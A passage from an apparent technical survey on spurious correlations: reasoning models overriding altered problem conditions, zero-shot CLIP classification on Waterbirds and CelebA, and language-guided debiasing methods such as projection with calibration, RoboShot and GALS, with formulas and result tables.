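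Reasoning helped considerably. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2 on the English questions, and the version without reasoning scored 40.3. On tasks that called for deliberately wrong answers, the scores were 58.4 and 21.9. Zhang and colleagues think reasoning gives a model a chance to reconsider the response it learned in fine-tuning.

### Familiar problems with an altered condition

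Reasoning can also lead a model back to a familiar pattern. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed a condition in well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer worked. In a variant of Fibonacci's puzzle about breeding rabbits, the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A model without extended reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and produced the usual Fibonacci sequence.

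To distinguish misreading an altered condition from overriding it, the researchers had another language model check whether the early part of each solution reflected the condition, then calculated accuracy on only the attempts that did. On altered competition problems, the early reasoning of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, reflected the condition more often than that of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, its counterpart without extended reasoning (82% against 76%), but its accuracy on those attempts was lower (49% against 59%). The margins of error overlap because the set has only 34 problems, but a second set of 50 showed a similar gap. Models that register a condition and then disregard it resemble agents that break explicit instructions during longer tasks.

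Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of the reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy dropped sharply once more than about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution. When reasoning models answered wrongly, that share grew as the reasoning went on. This may explain why reasoning helps in one benchmark and hurts in the other. An instruction to give wrong answers is central to the request, and a model can easily check a draft against it. An odd condition inside a famous problem can look like a mistake, and a model writing a long solution has many chances to "correct" it.

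### How far the early findings still hold

Misleading instructions now often change the behaviour of large models, but they still generally leave the behaviour of small models unchanged. Large models can also still fail to follow an instruction when a problem closely resembles a familiar one.

Sensitivity to answer labels has lasted longer. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) tested instruction-tuned models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with options labelled with letters, ordinary numbers or Roman numerals. The label style carries no information about the answer, but changing it caused significant drops in performance. Removing the instruction reduced performance further, by 10.84% with Roman numerals, so the models were also using the instruction to some extent.

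The findings about long definitions are the least certain to apply to current models. Yin and colleagues tested models of up to 3 billion parameters, and Kung and Peng tested models of up to 7 billion. In the first study, the larger model made more use of the details. Deleting text also cannot show whether a model would act on different text in its place. A stronger test is to change a definition's meaning and see whether the model's answers change accordingly, as researchers have done by swapping the definitions of categories in annotation guidelines.

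## Class names as the only specification in zero-shot image classification

A zero-shot image classifier receives the class names and no labeled examples. Those names, which can be shorter than a one-line instruction, have to specify the whole task. The standard example is CLIP, the vision-language model that Petryk and colleagues used on Waterbirds.

### How CLIP turns words into a classifier

CLIP has two parts. An image encoder converts a picture into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, and a text encoder converts a sentence into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on images and their captions. As Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, explain, this training pulls the vectors of a matching image and caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Within a batch of pairs, the model's probability that image i goes with its own caption is

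p(caption i | image i) = exp(cos(vᵢ, uᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(vᵢ, uⱼ)/τ)

where vᵢ is the image's vector, uⱼ is the vector of the j-th caption in the batch and τ is a constant. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Training raises this probability, along with the probability of picking the right image for each caption.

To classify birds, a user writes one phrase per class, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird". With no change to its weights, CLIP encodes both phrases and the picture, then predicts the class whose phrase has the higher cosine similarity to the picture.

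The picture's vector also reflects the background. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, break an image's vector down into a sum of contributions from parts of the encoder, some of which respond strongly to location. An invented example with three numbers per vector shows how such a contribution can decide the label:

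| Vector | Bird in general | Kind of bird (+ water, − land) | Scene (+ water, − land) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a waterbird" | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "A photo of a landbird" | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Contribution of the mallard | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Contribution of the forest | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Photo of a mallard in a forest | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The mallard alone has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the waterbird sentence and 0.74 with the landbird sentence. Adding the forest changes these to 0.67 and 0.79, so CLIP would classify the image as "landbird". The kind of bird contributes 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 towards the right answer, but the scene contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 towards the wrong one. The forest can change the classification only because the two sentences also differ in the scene column. If both had a zero there, the waterbird sentence would have the higher similarity with any background.

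Real class names differ in this way. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, compared the text vectors for landbirds and waterbirds with those for descriptions of land and water backgrounds. The landbird text had a similarity of 0.75 with land and 0.66 with water, while the waterbird text had a similarity of 0.70 with water and 0.65 with land.

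### Avoiding one biased dataset

The argument for relying on class names is that the classifier never sees the biased training set, so it cannot learn that set's correlation. Chuang and colleagues tested this by comparing classifiers that used only class names with simple linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors and the biased labels. They took the linear classifiers' scores from earlier work. The datasets were Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the label is blond or dark hair and the spurious feature is gender. ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14 are two of CLIP's image encoders. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

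| Dataset and image encoder | Class names only | Trained on the biased labels |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 39.6%, 77.3% | 7.9%, 93.5% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 45.3%, 84.4% | 65.9%, 97.6% |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 75.9%, 82.3% | 11.9%, 94.7% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 72.8%, 87.6% | 28.3%, 94.7% |

In three of the four rows, class names gave much better worst-group accuracy than training did. The exception is ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, where the trained classifier was 20.6 points better. Its training labels carried a misleading correlation, but it probably also learned from them which species count as waterbirds, which the class name does not specify.

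Even where class names did better on Waterbirds, the result was poor. Random guessing between the two classes would get about 50% in every group, and both zero-shot classifiers scored below that in their worst group. They did far better on hair colour. "Blond hair" is a common phrase with one obvious meaning, whereas "waterbird" is rare and ambiguous, so some of the errors on birds may come from the name.

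Captions are another source of error because they correlate with more than the object they name. Ye and colleagues point out that a caption usually names the main object and omits the background. If most photographs captioned "landbird" show land, the model can learn to match the word with the land as well as the bird. The training objective rewards this, since a lake in the picture helps the model pick out the caption about a duck from the others in the batch. Zero-shot CLIP avoids the correlation in the Waterbirds training set because it isn't trained on that set, but it has already learned a similar one from the web.

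*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence of this. It measures how far each group of Waterbirds images lies from the sentence "a photo of a waterbird", allowing for the spread of the group. For ViT-L/14, landbirds on water were on average closer to that sentence than waterbirds on land. In another CLIP encoder, Balasubramanian and colleagues neutralised ten parts that respond to location but not to birds, and worst-group accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.4%. They had rebuilt Waterbirds without background photographs that already contained birds, so mislabelled scenes cannot explain the errors.

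### Wording that should not matter

Zero-shot scores for the same model and dataset vary considerably between papers. The table again gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Image encoder | Chuang and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Hasanebrahimi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.6%, 77.3% | 41.0%, 88.7% | 35.4%, 80.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | 45.3%, 84.4% | 27.6%, 88.6% | 31.9%, 83.7% |
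| ViT-B/32 | Not tested | 27.5%, 80.4% | 41.4%, 68.5% |

The two worst-group figures for ViT-B/32 differ by 14 points, and those for ViT-L/14 by up to 18. Wording is one possible reason, since Chuang and colleagues wrote "This is a picture of a waterbird" and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues wrote "a photo of a waterbird". Their set-ups may have differed in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

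Ye and colleagues isolated the effect of template wording by testing 80 templates with the same class names. With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 39.6% for a template picked at random and 33.3% when they combined all 80. For a human reader, changing "a photo of a" to "a picture of a" doesn't change whether the label depends on the bird. A gain of five or ten points on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence for a new method unless the comparison holds the wording fixed.

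An obvious improvement would be to mention the background in the sentences, so that it no longer favours either class. If one sentence describes a waterbird on land and another a landbird on land, a forest background should match both equally well, and the classification should depend on the bird. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tried this with four sentences, one for each combination of bird and background. They also tested ALIGN and AltCLIP, two models similar to CLIP.

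| Model | Worst group, bird named | Worst group, bird and background named |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 49.8% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 43.5% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 10.4% |
| ALIGN | 50.3% | 5.8% |
| AltCLIP | 35.8% | 29.4% |

Only two of the five models improved, and two got much worse. Across all the datasets in the paper, which also include faces, chest X-rays and satellite images, naming the spurious feature lowered worst-group accuracy in nine of 12 comparisons. The extra words affected the models, but not in the way their meaning would suggest. This may be because CLIP gives too much weight to the largest object in a picture and the first word of a sentence, an explanation the researchers take from earlier work. Correcting the vectors directly has worked better than rewording.

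### Longer descriptions and random words

Users can also describe the class itself in more detail. In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2022), Menon and Vondrick asked a language model for visual features of each class and added them to the class name. For Waterbirds, one resulting sentence might be "a waterbird, which has webbed feet". The score for a class is the average similarity between the image and its K sentences:

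score(class) = (1/K) Σₖ cos(v, uₖ)

This raised accuracy on standard benchmarks, apparently because CLIP was detecting the features described. Roth, Kim and colleagues tested that interpretation in *Waffling around for Performance* (2023). Their method, WaffleCLIP, replaces the features with random words and strings of characters, and did about as well.

Averaging could explain this. Any added phrase, sensible or not, shifts the text vector a little. Over many phrases these shifts partly cancel, leaving a steadier estimate of CLIP's representation of the class name. The finding resembles Webson and Pavlick's result with irrelevant templates and has a similar limit. It shows that the improvement did not require the descriptions' content, but it does not show that CLIP always ignores content.

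Standard benchmarks are also poorly suited to testing whether a description helps a model recognize an object regardless of background, because object and background usually match in them. In Ye and colleagues' template experiment, averaging all 80 templates instead of using one random template raised average accuracy on Waterbirds in all five models tested, but lowered worst-group accuracy in four of them, by nearly 11 points for ViT-B/32. Averaging gives a steadier estimate of the class name's vector, so if that vector already points partly towards the usual background, the estimate will too. To show that a description of webbed feet helps a model identify a mallard in a forest, researchers would have to test it on such images and compare it with random words.

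### Backgrounds in newer tests

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) used ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, to build a much broader test than Waterbirds. They erased the original object from each of 1,137 scenes and pasted in other cut-out objects. They then ranked the pairings by how similar the pasted object's class is to the scene's original class, judging similarity by the weights that ten trained classifiers use for each class.

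Accuracy fell steadily as the pairing of object and scene became less natural, by about 9 to 19 points from the best-matched scenes to the worst. This held for all 35 models, including CLIP, so training on captions had not removed the dependence. It also held after the researchers accounted for the object's size and position. The drop came mainly from natural scenes, but in some scenes of human surroundings accuracy rose as the pairing became stranger.

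When the object was erased from the scene, six representative models still named it correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Using the background is therefore often reasonable on ordinary photographs, which helps explain why models learn to do it.

### Chat models that can see

A multimodal chat model passes the output of an image encoder to a language model, which can answer a full written question about the picture instead of matching it to a class name. The language model also contains far more information about birds than CLIP's text encoder does. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) reports that Waterbirds and CelebA no longer challenge such models, and looks for failures in ordinary photographs instead.

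They asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" For each object, GPT-4 proposed things that often appear near it, such as a road, and an object detector sorted the photographs by whether those things were present. The table shows how often five models answered "yes" on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, with and without the most influential of these cues.

| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, without cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, without cue |
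|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Every model missed more objects when the cue was absent and more often reported objects that weren't there when it was present. The figures are for the strongest cue found for each object, so a typical cue would have a smaller effect. Objects in unusual places may also be smaller or partly hidden, which would make them harder to recognise regardless of the cue. This wouldn't explain the false reports, because the object isn't in those pictures.

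In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined the mistakes of a chat model, GPT-4o, which had answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images incorrectly. GPT-4o picked out errors that a spurious feature might explain, and people confirmed 194 of them, or 1.7% of all its errors. The true share could be higher, because GPT-4o may have missed some cases. In one kind of case, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model answers that it is raining.

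After further checks with generated images, 124 of these questions remained. None of the 15 models tested, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 37.9% on the original images, which is below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%. The researchers chose the hard questions because GPT-4o had failed them, so these scores are weak evidence of how often such errors occur, but they do show that models from different companies tend to make the same errors.

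Unlike CLIP, a chat model can also be warned. Yang and colleagues told three models that an image might contain spurious features and asked them to describe these before answering. GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images rose from 16% to 42%, Llama-3.2-11B's from 35% to 50% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 38% to 52%, but all three were still wrong about half the time or more. Scores on ordinary questions changed by less than two points.

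Warnings helped less in the study by Hosseini and colleagues. Telling models to concentrate on key details and avoid misleading backgrounds increased false reports in all three models tested, and nearly doubled them in LLaVA, from 12.5% to 24.6%. Even naming the strongest cue for each object barely changed the recognition gap, which rose from 6.2 to 8.1 points in Qwen2-VL and fell from 10.4 to 9.6 points in Llama.

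All of these chat models are older or much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better. But newer models in the study were not consistently better than older ones. Qwen3.5 had a smaller recognition gap than Qwen2-VL on COCO but a larger one on ImageNet (13.8 points versus 6.7).

Part of the problem probably arises before the language model processes the question. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder alone and found an average recognition gap of about 6 points, close to Qwen2-VL's gap on the same images. A clearer question cannot change such an encoder's output, but it can change how the language model uses that output.

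## Using words to remove an unwanted visual feature

Language-guided debiasing uses words to make a classifier rely less on a spurious feature. Mentioning the background in CLIP's class sentences often made its classifications worse, but there are other ways to use words. One method is to name the unwanted feature, such as a water background, and remove it from a model's vectors without changing the model's weights. This requires few or no labeled images. Another is to name the wanted subject, such as a bird, and train a new classifier to rely on the part of the picture that shows it. This requires many labeled images, but the classifier can learn differences between species that CLIP hasn't learned.

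### Projecting out a named background

Chuang and colleagues describe the unwanted feature in a few sentences. For Waterbirds, these include "This is a land background" and "This is a picture of an ocean". The vectors of these sentences form the columns of a matrix A. They aim to subtract the part of a class sentence's vector z that the background vectors can account for.

That part is the combination Ac that comes closest to z. Minimising ‖z − Ac‖² gives AᵀAc = Aᵀz, so c = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀz. Subtracting Ac from z leaves

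z − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀz = P₀z, where P₀ = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

The projected text vectors are at right angles to every background vector. The method changes only the text vectors, but because P₀ is symmetric, the inner product of a projected sentence with a picture equals that of the original sentence with the projected picture. Projecting the sentence therefore also stops the picture's background from affecting the comparison.

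The earlier invented example of the mallard, without its number for birds in general, shows how this works and how it can go wrong. The first number in each vector now stands for the kind of bird and the second for the scene, and both are positive for water and negative for land. The landbird sentence's vector is the exact opposite of the waterbird sentence's, so the model answers "waterbird" when the product of the image's vector and the waterbird sentence's vector is positive.

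| | Original | Projecting out (0, 1) | Projecting out (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird sentence | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0) | (0.048, −0.036) |
| Product with a mallard in a forest, (0.3, −0.5) | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.032 |
| Product with a mallard on a lake, (0.3, 0.5) | 0.24 | 0.09 | −0.004 |

If the phrase "water background" has the vector (0, 1), it describes only the scene. Projecting it out removes the scene number, and the model recognises the mallard in both places. But water and waterbirds often appear together in CLIP's training data, so the phrase might instead have a vector like (0.6, 0.8), which points partly towards the bird. Projecting that out removes most of the information about the bird and leaves the waterbird sentence pointing slightly towards land. The model then misclassifies the mallard on the lake, which it got right before. This example exaggerates the damage because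 removing one of two dimensions leaves only one, but the same kind of error can occur in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

### Calibrating with pairs of sentences

To reduce such errors, Chuang and colleagues add pairs of sentences that describe the same bird against different backgrounds, such as a landbird with a land background and a landbird with a water background. After a good projection, the two sentences in a pair should have nearly the same vector. The researchers therefore look for a matrix P that stays close to P₀ but shrinks the differences within pairs:

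minimise ‖P − P₀‖² + (λ/|S|) Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

where S is the set of pairs, zᵢ and zⱼ are the vectors of one pair and λ sets how much the pairs count. The solution is

P* = P₀ (I + (λ/|S|) Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ)ᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse matrix is the calibration term. With a single pair whose vectors differ by d, it divides the part of a vector that lies along d by 1 + λ‖d‖² and leaves the rest unchanged. If d is (0, 0.2) in the invented example and λ is 1,000, as in the paper, the term divides the scene number by 41, which turns the waterbird sentence into (0.3, 0.007). That is enough to classify the mallard correctly in both places, even without the projection.

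Both sentences in a pair name the same bird, so subtracting one vector from the other cancels most of the information about the bird. The difference probably captures the background more cleanly than a background phrase alone. When Chuang and colleagues dropped the class names from the pairs, worst-group accuracy with CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder fell from 74.0% to 57.5% on Waterbirds and from 82.2% to 52.8% on CelebA.

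The table gives their main results, with worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second. On CelebA, the sentences to project out describe men and women.

| Dataset and image encoder | Class names only | Projection | Projection and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 39.6%, 77.3% | 48.1%, 83.6% | 74.0%, 78.7% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 45.3%, 84.4% | 61.4%, 86.4% | 68.8%, 84.5% |
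| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 75.9%, 82.3% | 61.4%, 86.4% | 82.2%, 84.4% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 72.8%, 87.6% | 71.1%, 87.0% | 76.1%, 86.2% |

Projection alone raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but lowered it on CelebA. The CelebA drop was larger for ResNet-50, but its size is uncertain because the paper prints identical projection results for ResNet-50 on CelebA and ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, so one of the two may be a copying error. The small CelebA drop for ViT-L/14 is unaffected. With calibration, worst-group accuracy was higher than the baseline for both models on both datasets.

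### Asking a language model for the phrases

In this method, a person still has to write the phrases. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, give that job to a language model. Their method, RoboShot, asks for the spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds and receives answers such as "water background" and "land background". Subtracting the vector of one phrase from that of the other gives an unwanted direction v. RoboShot also asks for the true characteristics of the birds, such as a short or long beak, and obtains a wanted direction u in the same way. It then changes the vector x of each picture:

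x ← x − (⟨x, v⟩/⟨v, v⟩) v

x ← x + (⟨x, u⟩/⟨u, u⟩) u

The paper's example is an image of a landbird over water, with 0.7 units of "water" and 0.3 of "landbird". It initially scores 0.1 as a waterbird and −0.1 as a landbird. The unwanted direction is imperfect because it includes 0.1 units of "landbird" along with 0.9 of "water", but removing it leaves the image with −0.02 units of "water" and 0.22 of "landbird". This raises the landbird score to 0.14, and adding the wanted direction raises it to 0.26.

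RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 27.9% to 54.4% with the ViT-B/32 encoder and phrases from ChatGPT. Most of the gain came from the removal step, which reached 50.4% alone, while adding the wanted direction alone reached 30.2%. With ALIGN, the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 41.0% and average accuracy from 72.0% to 50.9%. The large drop in average accuracy suggests that the method also removed information about the birds.

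RoboShot's results also depended on the language model. Adila and colleagues tried three weaker models (Flan-T5, GPT-2 and LLaMA) on four datasets and report that RoboShot still beat the zero-shot baseline. All three did so on Waterbirds, with worst-group accuracy between 32.4% and 39.9%, but across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, worst-group accuracy was above the baseline in six, equal to it in one and below it in five.

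### Comparing removal methods under one protocol

Zero-shot baselines vary so much between papers that results are comparable only within a single set of experiments. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested several methods under one protocol, including TIE, which Lu, Chai and Wang introduced in 2025. As they describe it, TIE shifts each picture's vector along a direction defined by phrases for the unwanted feature. Choosing the shift requires knowing the background of every test picture, but a variant uses CLIP's prediction instead.

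Their own method, Density-Aware Translation (DAT), also uses reference pictures. On Waterbirds, it takes 56 from the training set for each combination of bird and background, which is the total number of waterbirds on land in that set. It then calculates how isolated a new picture is from each group of references and adjusts the picture's similarity to that group's sentence:

adjusted score = similarity/(D + ε)^λ

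D grows as the picture becomes more isolated from the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The researchers set λ to 10 on Waterbirds, so a D of 1.2 divides the score by about 6. A variant of DAT uses CLIP to predict the backgrounds of the reference pictures but still needs their class labels.

The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Information beyond class names | Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-B/32 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
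|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | None | 41.4% | 31.9% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| Projection and calibration | Phrases | 55.0% | 58.9% | 77.9% | 77.7% |
| RoboShot | Phrases from a language model | 54.4% | 45.2% | 80.5% | 82.6% |
| TIE, guessed test labels | Phrases | 61.2% | 61.6% | 82.6% | 82.0% |
| TIE | Phrases and spurious labels for test pictures | 71.4% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| DAT, guessed spurious labels | Phrases and class-labeled pictures | 64.0% | 79.8% | 78.5% | 84.9% |
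| DAT | Phrases and pictures with class and spurious labels | 75.1% | 83.3% | 78.5% | 84.9% |

With phrases alone, the best method for each encoder gained about 20 to 30 points on Waterbirds but reached only about 61%. The higher figures all also required labels. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call DAT zero-shot because it doesn't change the model's weights, but it uses 224 labeled pictures, 112 of which contradict the background rule. These pictures supply much of the information that a description is supposed to replace, so DAT is weak evidence for what words can do. On CelebA with ViT-B/32, it did slightly worse than CLIP with class names only.

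Ye and colleagues' method, SAGE, is meant to work without naming the unwanted feature. For each picture, it compares 80 sentence templates and uses the one that produces the largest difference between the highest and lowest class scores. They argue that a background cue shared with the wrong class brings the scores closer together, so a large difference suggests that the template captures the object. But a strong background could also produce a large difference in favour of the wrong class.

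In their experiments, average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds across five models was 36.7% for the standard prompt, 38.4% for TIE with guessed labels, 41.5% for RoboShot and 44.9% for SAGE. A randomly chosen template reached 40.1%, so choosing the template by the difference in scores adds less than five points. For ViT-L/14, TIE with guessed labels scored 39.1%, but 61.6% in experiments by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues. This 22-point difference for the same method, model and dataset is larger than most differences between methods.

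*BiPrompt* (Gupta, Das and Sethi, 2026) works on the picture itself. In its Waterbirds tests, a segmentation model separates the foreground from the background. The method then makes small adjustments for each test picture so that the foreground alone gives the same prediction as the whole picture, and the background alone gives a different one. With ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.0% to 66.6%, slightly higher than the 65.3% reached by SEraser, the method it extends.

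In the same experiments, masking the background raised worst-group accuracy only to 51.5%. If the masks were accurate, the remaining errors came mostly from something other than the background. One likely cause is CLIP's poor representation of the concept "waterbird", which removing the background cannot correct.

### Training a classifier to rely on the named subject

Petryk and colleagues avoid that problem by using CLIP only to find the bird. A separate network learns from labeled pictures which birds are waterbirds. Their method, GALS ("Guiding visual Attention with Language Specification"), has three steps.

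For every picture, they use the same two phrases, "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird", which mention neither class. For each training picture and phrase, they make a saliency map that shows which regions raise CLIP's similarity score for the phrase. They do this with Grad-CAM, which takes the grids of activations in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder, weights each grid by how strongly the score responds to it, and adds the grids up. The map has only 7 × 7 cells, so the researchers enlarge it to the size of the picture. They average the maps for the two phrases and scale the values to between 0 and 1.

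Finally, they train a ResNet-50 with the loss

L = −(1/m) Σᵢ yᵢ log ŷᵢ + (λ/m) Σᵢ |(∂y/∂xᵢ)(1 − Aᵢ)|

where m is the number of pictures in a batch and Aᵢ is the map for picture xᵢ. The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels. In the second, ∂y/∂xᵢ measures how much the network's output would change if a pixel changed. Multiplying by 1 − Aᵢ makes this sensitivity costly outside the region that CLIP linked to the phrase. If a pixel on the bird has a map value of 0.9 and a pixel in the forest has 0.1, the same sensitivity costs nine times as much in the forest. The network is still free to learn which details of the bird matter, and it no longer needs CLIP once training is over.

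The table compares GALS with networks trained on the same images. Attention Branch Network (ABN) learns which parts of an image to focus on without using any text. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then the average accuracy across the four groups.

| Method | 95% of birds on the usual background | 100% on the usual background |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with class names | 43.5%, 73.2% | 43.5%, 73.2% |
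| ResNet-50 | 73.1%, 86.9% | 34.3%, 69.8% |
| ABN | 65.0%, 86.0% | 41.6%, 72.2% |
| GALS | 76.5%, 89.1% | 56.7%, 79.7% |

When every training picture had the usual background, GALS reached 56.7% accuracy on the worst group, 15 points above ABN and 22 above the plain ResNet-50. The labels matched the bird and the background equally well, so most of this gain must have come from the phrase and CLIP's ability to find what it names. Still, 56.7% is only slightly better than guessing between two classes. In a separate check, the most influential point was on the bird in 59% of pictures with GALS, 46% with the plain network and 26% with ABN.

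GALS also helped on photographs not edited to create a bias. In classifying five kinds of red meat from a noisy food dataset, using the phrases "an image of meat" and "a photo of meat" raised accuracy from 67.4% to 71.2%. For photographs whose captions mentioned a man or a woman, GALS used phrases that mentioned only "a person". The share of women the network classified as men fell from 28.6% to 22.6%, but its accuracy on men also fell, from 83.6% to 79.8%.

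### Adding language to fine-tuning

The 2023 paper *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* by Yang, Nushi and colleagues changes CLIP itself. The researchers keep both encoders fixed and train only the final layers that map pictures and sentences into the shared space. They add several terms to CLIP's usual loss, all with the form

−log [Σ exp(similarity to same group) / Σ exp(similarity to all)]

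A contrastive loss term falls as members of a group move closer together and further from everything else. The contrastive language loss applies this term to sentences, so that different templates for "waterbird" move closer together and away from those for "landbird". A spurious language loss does the same for sentences grouped by background, which should keep the background separate from the class name. Another term separates the images by class.

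The results depend greatly on the comparison. Each cell again gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, on Waterbirds.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9%, 90.8% | 34.0%, 88.5% |
| Ordinary classification loss | 54.4%, 93.5% | 58.1%, 96.8% |
| CLIP's usual loss | 77.1%, 81.3% | 89.7%, 97.2% |
| CLIP's usual loss with the added terms | 77.5%, 84.7% | 89.7%, 97.1% |

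On the worst group, continuing to train with CLIP's usual loss, which pairs each picture with a sentence containing its class name, did almost exactly as well as the paper's method. The loss terms that describe the background added 0.4 points for one encoder and nothing for the other. The gains of 23 and 32 points that the paper emphasises are over the ordinary classification loss.

On ImageNet, Yang and colleagues found that CLIP recognised only 30.8% of baby pacifiers when the picture had no baby in it. They fine-tuned CLIP on pacifiers and water bottles, the class it most often confused with pacifiers. Their method raised worst-group accuracy to 96.2%, and so did the ordinary classification loss. The test set has only 50 images per class, so a small difference between the two might not show up.

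The added terms affected which parts of an image CLIP relied on. For ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the worst-group score for how well the saliency map matched the bird's position rose from 0.128 to 0.499. For the larger encoder, it rose only from 0.697 to 0.711. The better maps brought almost no extra accuracy on Waterbirds, though they may matter in settings that the test set does not cover.

Words can also help researchers find the rare training pictures that contradict the spurious rule. In *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025), Jiang, Yang and colleagues use phrases such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" to have CLIP guess the background of each training picture. They then train a short sequence of vectors that takes the place of the words around each class name, and give more weight to small groups and groups the model gets wrong:

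weight of group g ∝ (1/N_g) exp[η(1 − p̄_g)]

N_g is the number of pictures in the group, p̄_g is the average probability the model gives to their correct label, and η sets how much weight difficulty gets. For ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 58.4% to 86.5%, close to the 87.4% of a standard method that uses true background labels. CLIP's guesses were only 72.0% accurate in the group where it did worst.

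This gain is larger than the one from using phrases with a frozen model, but most of the information comes from the pictures. The phrase identifies the exceptions, and their labels show that the bird determines the correct label. Fully confounded data would contain no exceptions for the phrase to identify.

### Naming, locating and separating the feature

All of these methods except SAGE and BiPrompt need phrases that name the unwanted feature or the wanted subject. The subject is usually easy to name, but the unwanted feature may not be. To find such features, Yang and colleagues used an object detector to list the other objects in each ImageNet picture, then compared CLIP's accuracy with and without each object. Few people would have thought to project out rings, for example, but CLIP was 15.2 points more accurate on whistles when a ring was present, and tended to confuse whistles with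 padlocks when there was none.

A person still has to interpret the results of a search like this. For example, accuracy may drop for taxis that are not yellow, but colour is a useful clue to what a taxi is, so someone has to decide whether the model should use it. *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) improves several automatic searches by keeping only the parts of each picture that the biased classifier relies on. These searches look for groups of pictures that the classifier gets wrong, so they would find nothing in a dataset where the unwanted rule always works.

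The model may fail to find what a phrase names, even when the phrase is right. Petryk and colleagues show pictures in which CLIP's map missed the bird or the meat, and the trained network then relied on the wrong region too. They expect similar trouble with longer phrases such as "the person in the blue shirt sitting next to the table". Specialised images are also difficult. On chest X-rays, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that projection with calibration left the worst-group accuracy of a medical version of CLIP at 44.8%, while RoboShot lowered it to 32.8%. The problem could lie in the phrases or in how the model interprets them.

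Finally, GALS can separate the wanted and unwanted features only if they occupy different parts of the picture. The researchers' counterexample is classifying people's ages when age is confounded with race, since both show in the same face. CelebA is less clear-cut. Marani and colleagues used a text-guided segmentation model to mark the hair and the face separately, and found that a biased hair-colour classifier relied more on the face in the cases they examined. A map for "hair" could exclude the face, but no map can separate the hair's colour from its length and style, which also carry information about gender.

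Projection only needs the features to have different directions in CLIP's space, so they can be in the same place in the image. Hair colour and gender seem to meet this condition reasonably well, since CLIP identifies gender in CelebA with at least 95.8% accuracy in every group and calibration improved hair classification. When the directions overlap, projection also removes part of the wanted feature. If the cosine between them is 0.9, only √(1 − 0.9²), or about 44%, of the wanted vector's length remains.

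### What validation images contribute

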